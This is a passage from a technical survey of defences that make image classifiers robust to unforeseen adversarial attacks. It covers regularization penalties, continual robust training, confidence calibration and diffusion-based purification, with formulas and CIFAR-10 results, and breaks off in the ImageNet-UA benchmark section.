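On CIFAR-10, most of the gain in union accuracy comes from better accuracy against warping. Accuracy on the training attack holds steady or rises slightly, while clean accuracy falls by 3 points with L2 training and by 10 to 13 points with L∞ training. The tradeoff is worse on CIFAR-100, where adding the penalty to L∞ training lowers clean accuracy by 6 points and raises union accuracy by 1 point. The comparison holds the training limit fixed rather than clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the penalty improves union accuracy more than a larger training limit would for the same loss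 of clean accuracy.

The best result came from adding the penalty to PAT with a small LPIPS limit of 0.5. Union accuracy rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 85.1%. PAT alone reached a similar union accuracy only at a limit of 1, where its clean accuracy was much lower. But the result depends heavily on the penalty weight, λ. With λ halved, union accuracy was 3.7%. A defender who has never seen the attacks can't use them to tune λ.

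### Penalizing change without running an attack

The variation penalty still needs an attack to find the two most distant versions of each image. *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) uses random changes instead. Manifold regularization assumes that real images fill only a small, smooth part of the space of all possible images, and it trains the network so that its output changes little near that part.

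They treat stability and accuracy as separate goals. A classifier is stable at an image if no allowed change alters its answer, even if the answer is wrong. Robustness is stability plus a correct answer. For each training image x, their method adds or subtracts ε at random for every pixel value, which gives a pattern p, and then makes the opposite copies x⁺ = x + p and x⁻ = x − p. Training minimizes

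$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)+\gamma_I\|f(x_i^+)-f(x_i^-)\|_2^2+\gamma_H\,H(x_i^+,x_i^-)\Big]+\gamma_K\|\theta\|_2^2$$

The γ values are weights, and the last term is the usual penalty on large network weights θ. The first penalty compares the outputs on the two copies. The second, H, compares how the network arrives at those outputs. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and if every unit has the same state for both copies, the network acts as the same affine function on them and on every point between them. Counting the units that switch gives no useful gradient, so H uses a smooth substitute for each unit:

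$$\big|\tanh(\alpha u^+)-\tanh(\alpha u^-)\big|$$

where u⁺ and u⁻ are the unit's inputs for the two copies. With their setting of α = 8, a change from 0.5 to −0.5 switches the unit off and gives almost 2, the maximum. A change from 2.5 to 1.5 is just as large but leaves the unit on, and gives almost 0.

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the two penalties together gave 40.5% accuracy under L∞ PGD, compared with 20.1% for the output penalty alone and 24.9% for the switching penalty alone. Under AutoAttack, the network trained with both penalties had 36.9% accuracy for L∞ and 57.5% for L2 at a radius of 0.5. It also had 66.0% accuracy against a Wasserstein attack, which moves brightness between pixels, with limits on how much and how far. Its accuracy on clean images was only 70.0%.

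Jin and Rinard compare their L2 result with a figure of under 5% for an L∞-trained network, but later tests found that ordinary adversarial training transfers much better than that. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained ResNet-18, described earlier, did better than the manifold-regularized network against L2 attacks of the same radius, against L∞ attacks, and on unaltered images. The clearer advantage of manifold regularization is speed. Training took three hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for PGD training, a figure Jin and Rinard took from other work.

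A verification program proved that a smaller network was robust to L∞ changes of 8/255 on 21.0% of test images. The network classified only 36.7% of unaltered images correctly.

### Treating attacks as training domains

A defender who has several attacks can use the differences between them as a guide to future ones. Domain generalization does this with ordinary data by training a network on several sources, called domains, so that it should also work on a source it has never seen. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) treated each attack as a domain.

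To check that attacks differ in this sense, they trained a vision transformer to identify which of nine sets of altered images a CIFAR-10 image came from. It was right 45.1% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of the sets used the same norm and limit and differed only in how the attack searched.

Their training method, risk extrapolation (REx), adds the variance of the losses across attacks to the average loss:

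$$L_{\mathrm{REx}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(D(x)),y)+\beta\operatorname*{Var}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(D(x)),y)$$

where D runs over the training attacks. Suppose one network has losses of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.4 on three attacks and another has 0.7, 0.9 and 1.1. The first has the lower average, 0.8 against 0.9, but its variance is 0.24, compared with 0.03 for the second. With β = 1, REx prefers the second network (0.93 against 1.04). The idea is that an attacker will move further in whatever direction the training attacks already show a weakness.

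Ibrahim and colleagues added REx to two methods described earlier, avg and MSD. They trained the avg network on unaltered images and on images attacked with L∞ PGD, L∞ DeepFool and L2 Carlini–Wagner. The "new" column is for the union of AutoAttack and stronger settings of L∞ PGD and DeepFool, which were not used to train any network in the table.

| CIFAR-10 training | Unaltered | New Lp attacks | All Lp attacks | StAdv | ReColorAdv |
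|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ PGD | 80.8 | 28.9 | 16.9 | 12.1 | 50.5 |
| Avg | 80.0 | 16.9 | 14.2 | 4.0 | 24.5 |
| Avg and REx | 76.8 | 27.9 | 23.5 | 31.8 | 63.5 |
| MSD | 78.6 | 27.4 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 56.0 |
| MSD and REx | 77.4 | 30.3 | 19.6 | 22.7 | 58.2 |

REx greatly improves the avg network, but that network was a weak starting point. Plain L∞ training does better than avg without REx in every column and about as well as avg with REx on the new Lp attacks (28.9% against 27.9%). Across all Lp attacks, avg with REx does better than L∞ training (23.5% against 16.9%), largely because the avg networks trained on the Carlini–Wagner attack and the L∞ network did not.

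Warping and recolouring are a better test because no network trained on anything like them. Avg with REx beats L∞ training by 20 points on warping and 13 on recolouring. The avg network without REx trained on the same attacks and did far worse, so the gain can't come from the choice of training attacks.

On MNIST, REx raised union accuracy over all the Lp attacks from 3.4% to 25.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 99.0% to 90.0%. Ibrahim and colleagues note that none of these results guarantees robustness to untested attacks.

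### Updating a classifier after deployment

All these methods leave classifiers much less accurate against new attacks than against familiar ones, but a developer can replace a classifier after deploying it. *Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) defined a setting for this called continual adaptive robustness. In this setting, the attacker and defender both learn about attacks over time, and the defender adapts the classifier to each one without losing robustness to earlier ones. *Auto-ART*, an April 2026 review of the field, describes the setting as connecting multi-attack robustness to an open world.

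Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, gave the goal a precise form. Let K(t) be the attacks that the defender knows at time t, and h_t the network in use. The union loss over K(t) must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\max_{P\in K(t)}\ell\big(h_t(P(x)),y\big)\;\le\;\begin{cases}\delta_{\text{unknown}} & \text{within a time }\Delta t\text{ of a new attack}\\ \delta_{\text{known}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

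where δ_unknown is larger than δ_known. The defence may do worse for a grace period Δt after an attack becomes known, but it may not collapse, and it must recover by the end of that period.

Existing methods meet only part of this goal. Retraining from scratch on every known attack eventually gives good robustness but needs a long grace period. A single network built for unforeseen attacks needs no updates, but its loss stays high.

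In continual robust training, developers use fine-tuning to try to protect a network against new attacks. They first train the network on the known attacks, then briefly continue training it when a new one appears. This further training can use only the new attack, or it can also replay old ones by running them again on the training images. Replay can use the worst known attack for each image, as in the max method, or draw one attack per batch, as in E-AT.

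### Penalizing movement of the scores

Fine-tuning alone tends to damage earlier robustness, so Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added a penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), to both the initial training and the updates:

$$R_{\mathrm{ALR}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m d_C(x_i),\qquad d_C(x)=\max_{a\in C(x)}\big\|h(a)-h(x)\big\|_2$$

Here h gives the scores for all labels, C(x) is the perturbation set of the attack in use, and d_C(x) is the furthest the attack can move the scores from those of the original image x. Variation is similar, but it measures how far apart the attack can push the scores of two altered versions of the image. Variation is at least as large as this distance, because the original is itself in the perturbation set, and at most twice as large, by the triangle inequality. The two penalties should therefore behave similarly, and they did in tests.

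The penalty comes from a bound on the difference in loss between two attacks, where attack 1 has the higher loss:

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\big(d_{C_1}(x_i)+d_{C_2}(x_i)\big)+D$$

C₁ and C₂ are the two attacks' perturbation sets, M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the scores, and D accounts for the error in estimating an average from n images. The bound holds because how far each attack can move the scores limits how far it can move the loss from its clean value. Unlike the 2022 bound, it doesn't require one perturbation set to contain the other.

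It does not remove the earlier difficulty, though. If attack 2 always finds the worst change in its set, its loss can't be below the clean loss, so the second distance no longer matters and the gap depends only on how far the more damaging attack moves the scores. If that attack is unknown, a penalty on the known attack helps only if the two distances tend to fall together, which is much like assuming an expansion function exists.

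### One sequence of four attacks

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet. The defender first knows only L2 attacks, then learns in turn of StAdv, L∞ attacks and recolouring. Initial training takes 100 epochs and each update takes 10. The first table shows what happens when each update uses only the newest attack, with no penalty:

| Stage | Unaltered | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColorAdv | Union of all four |
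|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on L2 | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| After the StAdv update | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| After the L∞ update | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| After the ReColorAdv update | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |

The StAdv update raises accuracy against warping from 2.1% to 54.5%, but the L∞ update then reduces it to 11.2%. Accuracy against L2 attacks falls by 24 points in the first update and then recovers, because L∞ training also protects against small L2 changes.

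The second table shows the same sequence with the penalty and with replay of one attack per batch:

| Stage | Unaltered | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColorAdv | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on L2 | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| After the StAdv update | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 15.3 |
| After the L∞ update | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.5 |
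| After the ReColorAdv update | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 |

With the penalty, a network trained only on L2 attacks has 31.3% union accuracy before any update, and three updates together add less than 4 points. An update for one attack can also make a network more vulnerable to later ones. The first update, which trains on warps, halves union accuracy because it removes much of the network's resistance to L∞ attacks, which the defender doesn't yet know about.

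Replay and the penalty each reduce forgetting. At the end of the sequence, union accuracy was 2.5% with neither, 19.2% with the penalty alone, 29.4% with replay alone and 34.9% with both.

Replaying the worst attack for each image, without the penalty, did slightly better, at 36.0%. Its last update took 8.5 hours, compared with 3.4 for the penalty with replay. Both methods took about 27 hours in total, because the penalty doubles the initial training time. The penalty therefore mainly moves training time from the updates, when attackers may already be active, to before deployment.

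Training from scratch on all four attacks with the max method reached 37.4% and took 61 hours, while drawing attacks at random from the start reached 30.8% and took 13 hours. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch beat the updated networks.

Further tests compared penalties used in initial training by measuring union accuracy over 12 attacks. For models trained against L2 attacks, it rose from 0.1% without a penalty to 5.4% with variation regularization and 5.9% with ALR, so an attacker who can try all 12 attacks still succeeds almost every time. Penalizing score changes under random uniform noise, which can be computed without running an attack, did just as well at 6.2%. But when models were updated for new attacks, noise penalties often lowered union accuracy, while ALR usually raised it, in one case by 8.7 points.

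As with PAT, accuracy depends heavily on the penalty weight, λ. In these tests, an L2-trained network with λ = 0.5 had 17.4% accuracy against StAdv, while the one in the table above, with λ = 1, had 48.2%.

*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) found the same forgetting when it ran adversarial training on sequences of two and three attacks, and the forgetting was worse when the sequence went from difficult attacks to easy ones. Its remedy is pseudo-replay, which uses the network's own earlier outputs and stand-ins for the old attacks' images. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) keeps specialized modules and learns which to combine, so that new training need not overwrite what the network learned from earlier attacks.

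### Choosing the next attack to train on

Replaying every known attack on every image takes a lot of computation once the list grows long. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, run one attack per training step and treat the choice of attack as a bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler who must divide plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and machines that are largely untried. They first published the method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), in November 2025.

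They also give a reason for forgetting. When training on one attack moves the weights by Δθ, the average risk R over two attacks changes by at most roughly

$$-\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi+\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

where ψ is the angle between the gradient of the average risk and that of the attack in use, and λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the average risk. The gain grows with the length of the move and the harm with its square. Once the move is longer than 2‖∇R‖cos ψ/λ_max, the average risk may rise. With a gradient of 0.5, a cosine of 0.6 and a curvature of 10, that length is 0.06. Many steps in a row on one attack can easily go too far, so CAS switches between attacks often.

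CAS scores each attack by two effects:

1. **Its own progress.** CAS fits a line to the logarithm of the attack's loss over its most recent uses. A steeper fall gives a higher reward.
2. **Its effect on other attacks.** When another attack's loss changes between two uses, CAS divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often it used them. If the loss against blur falls from 1.0 to 0.9 and three of the ten steps in between used snow, snow gets 0.3 × log(1.0/0.9), or about 0.03.

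This division is crude, since an attack that did harm still earns credit if the others did more good. CAS adds the two effects into a reward R_v and computes a score

$$\tilde R_v=\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}$$

where N_v counts how often it has chosen attack v. It then picks attacks at random in proportion to their scores, multiplied by any importance weights that the developer sets. Suppose it has chosen one attack 50 times and another 5 times, with rewards of 0.02 and 0. With α = 10 and equal importance, the scores are 1.62 and 2.27. The rarely used attack has the lower reward but still gets 58% of the choices.

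In the November 2025 experiments, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned robust networks on 21 attacks. They gave half the total weight to the three Lp attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to snow, fog and blur on SVHN. The table shows weighted average accuracy over all 21 attacks:

| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random attack (SAT) | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
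| E-AT | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| Attacks in a fixed order | 51.2 | 27.1 | 53.0 | 2,375 |
| Every attack, avg | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
| CAS | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |

CAS has the highest accuracy on each dataset and also the highest clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it leads by only 0.3 and 0.4 points, about as much as its results varied between runs. The larger benefit comes from running one attack per step instead of all 21, which takes a twentieth of the time. The simplest method of choosing the attack at random saves that time too.

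The 2025 paper describes CAS as improving robustness to unforeseen attacks, but it tests on the same 21 attacks used for fine-tuning. It also reports averages, so the results don't show how CAS would do against an attacker who picks the best attack for each image. CAS could still serve as a replay rule after an update, because a newly added attack would have a low count, so training would choose it often.

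### Who finds the attack first

Dai, Xiang and colleagues describe three ways a new attack may be discovered. Researchers may publish it, so attackers and defenders learn of it together. A company's own security team may find it first and have time to prepare. Or an attacker may find it and tell nobody.

The formal goal for continual robust training covers the first two cases but not the third. It measures loss only over K(t), the attacks the defender knows about, and the grace period starts when the defender learns of an attack. A defence could therefore meet the goal while an attacker used a secret method for months. The fine-tuning procedure does not detect such an attack, so someone has to notice the misclassified inputs and work out how the attacker made them.

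Even after an attack is published, the old network, which has never trained on it, stays in use until its replacement is ready. Initial training with the penalty is most valuable in this period. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, accuracy against StAdv on its first appearance was 2.1% without the penalty and 48.2% with it. The penalty made little difference when L∞ attacks appeared, with the replay networks at 14.4% accuracy without it and 15.4% with it. While waiting for the update, an operator could also have the classifier decline to classify suspicious inputs.

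Fine-tuning in these experiments also assumes that the defender can run the attack on the whole training set. After a real incident, the defender may have only a few altered images. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) addresses this case by adapting to each new attack from a few examples, with limited memory for old ones. Its performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew, so the paper suggests that a defence adapted to enough different attacks might eventually need few updates. The CIFAR-10 sequence above gives some reason to doubt this, since updating the network for one attack weakened it against a later one.

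## Rejecting or cleaning suspicious inputs

A classifier that may decline to answer only has to avoid confident mistakes on altered images, rather than label every one correctly. Other methods clean the image with an image generator before classifying it, or use the generator itself as the classifier. These methods may protect against a wider range of attacks than adversarial training does, but stronger attacks have since removed much of the protection that researchers first reported for cleaning.

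### Training for low confidence

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to give the correct label high confidence throughout the perturbation set. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that this behaviour can't sensibly extend beyond the set, because high confidence in any label is unjustified far from real images. Their method (CCAT) trains the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows, in the hope that its confidence will also be low on perturbations it was not trained on.

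For half of each batch, CCAT searches for the L∞ change δ that gives some wrong label the highest confidence. It then trains on the altered image with a softened target:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct label, K is the number of labels, and ρ = 10. With ten labels and a change of a tenth of the limit, λ is 0.35 and the target for the correct label is 41%. At half the limit, λ is 0.001 and every label gets about 10%. The other half of the batch stays unaltered and keeps its true labels, so the loss for a batch of B images is

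$$\sum_{b=1}^{B/2}L\big(f(x_b+\delta_b),\tilde y_b\big)+\sum_{b=B/2+1}^{B}L\big(f(x_b),y_b\big)$$

This can also help when the perturbation set is too large. Suppose there are only two possible images, exactly ε apart, with different labels. Adversarial training pushes the classifier to predict both labels confidently at each image, so at best it gets the rarer image wrong. CCAT's target at distance ε is uniform, so it doesn't favour either label, and Stutz and colleagues proved that the best classifier under their loss gets both images right.

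At test time, the network refuses any image whose highest label probability is below a threshold τ. The threshold is chosen so that the network refuses at most 1% of the unaltered images it classifies correctly, and the attacks are not used to choose it.

### Counting errors when refusals are allowed

Stutz and colleagues measure a thresholded error:

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau)=\frac{\text{images with an allowed version that the network accepts and gets wrong}}{\text{images with any allowed version that the network accepts}}$$

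The unaltered image is an allowed version, so nearly every image counts in the denominator. Unlike ordinary robust accuracy, the thresholded error doesn't count a refusal as a mistake. Suppose a network accepts all 100 unaltered images. An attacker causes confident mistakes on 50, gets only low-confidence wrong labels on 40, which the network refuses, and fails on 10. The thresholded error is 50%, but ordinary robust accuracy is 10%. Which number matters depends on what happens to refused images. If a person checks them, the 40 refusals do little harm, but an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working has succeeded on 90 images.

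The table gives thresholded errors on CIFAR-10 in percent, so lower is better. Every network could refuse images, under the same rule. MSD was trained on all three norms, with smaller L1 and L2 limits than those tested. The other networks were trained only on L∞ changes of up to 0.03. In the frame attack, the attacker may repaint a three-pixel border.

| Training | Unaltered | L∞, 0.03 | L∞, 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 24 | Frame |
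|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks | 18.3 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 79.6 |
| L∞, with TRADES | 13.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 | 72.1 |
| MSD | 17.6 | 53.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 68.6 | 82.6 |
| CCAT | 6.7 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 | 66.1 |

CCAT has the lowest error on L2, L1 and frame attacks, and on unaltered images. The L2 limit is four times the customary one and the L1 limit is twice the customary one, so these are hard tests. But CCAT does worst on the attack it trained on, and doubling the L∞ limit defeats it almost completely. This counts against the explanation for why it works, since low confidence should extend most easily to larger changes of the same kind. CCAT does better on the SVHN house numbers, with an error of 53.1% at the doubled L∞ limit and 29.0% against L2 attacks, compared with 87.1% and 99.5% for adversarial training.

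CCAT is also hard to attack, which makes its error harder to measure. On SVHN, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6%, while 84 runs of seven attacks together produced 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take this as a sign of strength, but it also suggests that more attacks would raise CCAT's measured error further.

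A separate detector can also fail against attacks under norms it was not trained on. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept a classifier fixed and trained a second network, the verifier, on L∞ attacks aimed at both. The system refuses an image when the verifier gives the classifier's label too little probability, with thresholds set to refuse about 5% of unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the verifier missed 57% of the L∞ attacks and 96% of the L2 attacks that fooled the classifier. The L2 limit was six times the customary one. On STL-10, another set of photographs, the verifier missed 38% of the L2 attacks. Four simpler detectors, based on confidence or internal activations, missed 97% to 100% of L∞ attacks designed to evade them.

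### Cleaning with a diffusion model

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which leaves the classifier as it is and first cleans every image with a diffusion model:

1. Add random noise to the possibly attacked image x_a:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

2. Run the diffusion model from noise level t* back to zero, which gives a clean-looking image.
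3. Classify the result with an ordinary network.

The setting t* runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise), and α falls as t* rises. At t* = 0.1, α is about 0.9, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. An L∞ change of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise is about five times as large as the attacker's change. Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise also destroys what the image shows.

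Neither the generator nor the classifier trains on attacks, so the method does not appear to be tied to any particular perturbation set. *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2022) presents this as the main advantage of a similar method. But the best noise level depends on the attack. Nie and colleagues found the best t* to be 0.075 for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv.

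With t* fixed at 0.125, they reported that DiffPure reached 70.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks, 70.9% against L2 attacks of size 1, and 55.0% against StAdv. It beat the networks that Laidlaw and colleagues had trained against each attack by more than 20 points for L∞ and L2 and by one point for StAdv. If these numbers had held up, DiffPure would have largely solved the transfer problem for these three attacks.

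### Attacking the whole pipeline

The reported robustness was too high because the attacks used to measure it relied on inaccurate gradients. A white-box attacker needs the gradient through the classifier and every denoising step, but storing all the steps takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving another equation. This method needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

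In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead computed the gradient through a shorter version of the cleaning process that removes the same noise in fewer steps. Because cleaning is random, they averaged each gradient over 20 runs. PGD with these gradients reduced DiffPure's L∞ accuracy to 46.8%, while AutoAttack with the same gradients reduced it to 63.6%.

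Later researchers obtained full gradients with checkpointing, which stores the intermediate images and recomputes each step when the gradient calculation reaches it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5. One new source, *ADBM* (2024), proposes a modified purifier. The other two are *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026).

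| Test of DiffPure | Gradient | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | 70.6 | 78.6 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Shortened process | 46.8 | 79.5 |
| *ADBM*, 2024 | Full | 45.8 | – |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Full | 44.5 | 72.7 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Full | 41.8 | 77.7 |

L∞ accuracy fell by 24 to 29 points, while L2 accuracy changed much less. Most of these tests used about 500 images, and their settings differed slightly, so gaps of two or three points between rows mean little. On ImageNet, Du and colleagues measured 22% and 34% for two classifiers, compared with the 40.9% and 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had reported.

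The accuracy of other cleaning methods fell further. Their developers had often tested them with BPDA, an attack that computes gradients as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this approximation works poorly on diffusion models, which noticeably change even unaltered images. Du and colleagues measured 86.1% L∞ accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, more than twice the figure under full gradients. GDMP, which steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, had 75.6% accuracy under BPDA but only 24.1% when Lee and Kim attacked it. Without the steering, its accuracy was 38.4%, so a feature meant to improve the defence had weakened it.

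A test can also make an attack look too strong. If it counts a success whenever one random cleaning run leads to a wrong label, it includes many images that the system usually labels correctly. DiffPure's reported accuracy against an earlier attack, DiffAttack, was 46.9%. When Du and colleagues cleaned each image from that attack 50 times and combined the predictions, accuracy was 61.6%. Their own result of 41.8% also comes from 50 runs.

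Much of DiffPure's robustness seems to come from randomness rather than from removing the attack. When Nie and colleagues replaced the random denoising with a deterministic version, L∞ accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random choices and concluded that the models mainly avoid effective attack directions and cannot remove perturbations.

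Cleaning inputs with DiffPure before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier doesn't reliably help either. Nie and colleagues reported a gain, but Lee and Kim found that cleaning lowered one such classifier's accuracy under L∞ attacks from 69.0% to 58.2%, and to 53.0% when DiffPure added more noise.

### Classifying with the diffusion model

Chen and colleagues blamed the ordinary classifier that receives the cleaned image. In their tests, the cleaned image still showed the right kind of object, but enough of the attack remained to fool the classifier. Their robust diffusion classifier (RDC) does without one. It uses a conditional diffusion model, which takes a label as an extra input, and measures how well each label helps the model predict noise added to the image:

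$$\ell_y(x)=\mathbb E_{\epsilon,t}\big[w_t\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\|_2^2\big],\qquad p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\ell_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{-\ell_k(x)}}$$

Here x_t is the image with noise ε added at level t, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, and w_t is a weight. With only two labels, if the error is 10 for "cat" and 12 for "dog", "cat" gets 88%. By Bayes' theorem, these percentages approximate the probability of each label if all labels are equally common.

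This classifier alone had only 35.9% accuracy against L∞ attacks. Before classifying an image, RDC therefore adjusts it with five gradient steps that make the noise easier to predict without a label. These steps change no pixel value by more than 8/255.

### What survives on unseen attacks

Chen and colleagues compared RDC, DiffPure and adversarially trained networks on 512 CIFAR-10 images, with attacks limited to an L2 norm of 0.5. The training data for the networks trained against L∞ and L2 attacks also included synthetic images from a diffusion model.

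| Defence | Unaltered | L∞ | L2 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ adversarial training | 93.4 | 70.9 | 69.7 | 2.9 |
| L2 adversarial training | 95.9 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 5.1 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 75.6 | 47.1 | 64.1 | 39.7 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 91.0 | 44.5 | 72.7 | 12.9 |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.125 | 87.5 | 40.6 | 75.6 | 12.9 |
| Diffusion classifier alone | 93.6 | 35.9 | 77.0 | 93.6 |
| RDC | 89.9 | 75.7 | 82.0 | 89.5 |

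Against L2 attacks, DiffPure keeps an advantage of three to six points over L∞ training. Against L∞ attacks, it does worse than the L2-trained network, which was not trained on them either. Its protection against warping, which had looked like the clearest benefit, is mostly gone. It still beats the L∞- and L2-trained networks on warping, but PAT is three times as accurate as DiffPure.

DiffPure also can't defend against colour-related corruptions, as Nie and colleagues acknowledged. *TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for a version of DiffPure against DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth changes guided by measures such as LPIPS instead of an Lp limit. The cleaning model needs suitable training data. Du and colleagues found that a related purifier gave 35.5% accuracy against L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 when its diffusion model had trained on CIFAR-10, but 7.7% when it had trained on pictures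 of food.

RDC's results are far better, but its StAdv score needs checking. The diffusion classifier alone is exactly as accurate under StAdv as on unaltered images, even though it loses 58 points to L∞ changes. The StAdv attack may have failed to find damaging warps.

The L∞ result has better support. Chen and colleagues found that RDC's gradients vary little between random runs, unlike DiffPure's. They also compared BPDA with exact gradients, but only on a version with one adjustment step because of memory limits. That version's accuracy was 69.9% under BPDA and 69.5% with exact gradients. The result for the full five-step version still relies on approximate gradients.

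Recent purification papers such as *AMRM-Pure* (2026) test with full gradients, but the old numbers are still used for comparison. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) compares its randomized network's 76.6% L∞ accuracy with an original DiffPure result of 71.3%. The 76.6% figure comes from a version of AutoAttack for randomized models, and Lee and Kim had found AutoAttack much weaker than PGD against DiffPure.

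### The cost at test time

Adversarial training does its expensive work before deployment, while cleaning repeats it for every image:

| Defence | Work per test image |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training or CCAT | One pass through the classifier |
| Separate verifier | One pass through each of two networks |
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | About 100 denoising steps, then one classification |
| Lee and Kim's improved purifier | 4,700 denoising steps and ten classifications |
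| RDC | Five gradient steps, then one pass for each noise level |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's two networks took 0.36 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time tasks. Lee and Kim's purifier cleans each image in eight rounds and repeats this process ten times, which raised L∞ accuracy from 46.8% to 55.8%. That is still below the 63.4% of an adversarially trained network of the same size.

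RDC would need a separate pass for every label at every noise level, but Chen and colleagues changed the model's last layer to handle all the labels at once. Using fewer noise levels saves more time and barely affects clean accuracy, but it significantly lowers robust accuracy.

Slow defences also take a long time to test. According to Du and colleagues, a 100-step attack on DiffPure can take several days, so researchers usually test on a few hundred images and have little time to try many different attacks.

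## Benchmarks built from held-out attacks

Researchers usually choose their own test attacks, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. Some benchmarks fix the attacks, their strengths and the scoring formula, and for a few, developers are also asked not to train on the test attacks. One of these is ImageNet-UA, which has two versions with different attacks and scores. Kang, Sun and three others published the first in 2019, and a larger team led by Kaufmann rebuilt the benchmark in 2023.

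### Scoring one attack at six strengths

A robust accuracy of 40% would be poor against a faint change and excellent against a severe one. The 2019 version therefore compares a network with specialists trained on the attack in question. Its score for attack A is called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

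M is the network and ε₁ to ε₆ are six attack strengths. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy the researchers obtained against each strength by training a ResNet-50 on the same attack, possibly at a different strength.

The following calculation uses the published ATA values for elastic warping on ImageNet-100 and invented accuracies for the network:

| Strength | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
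|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
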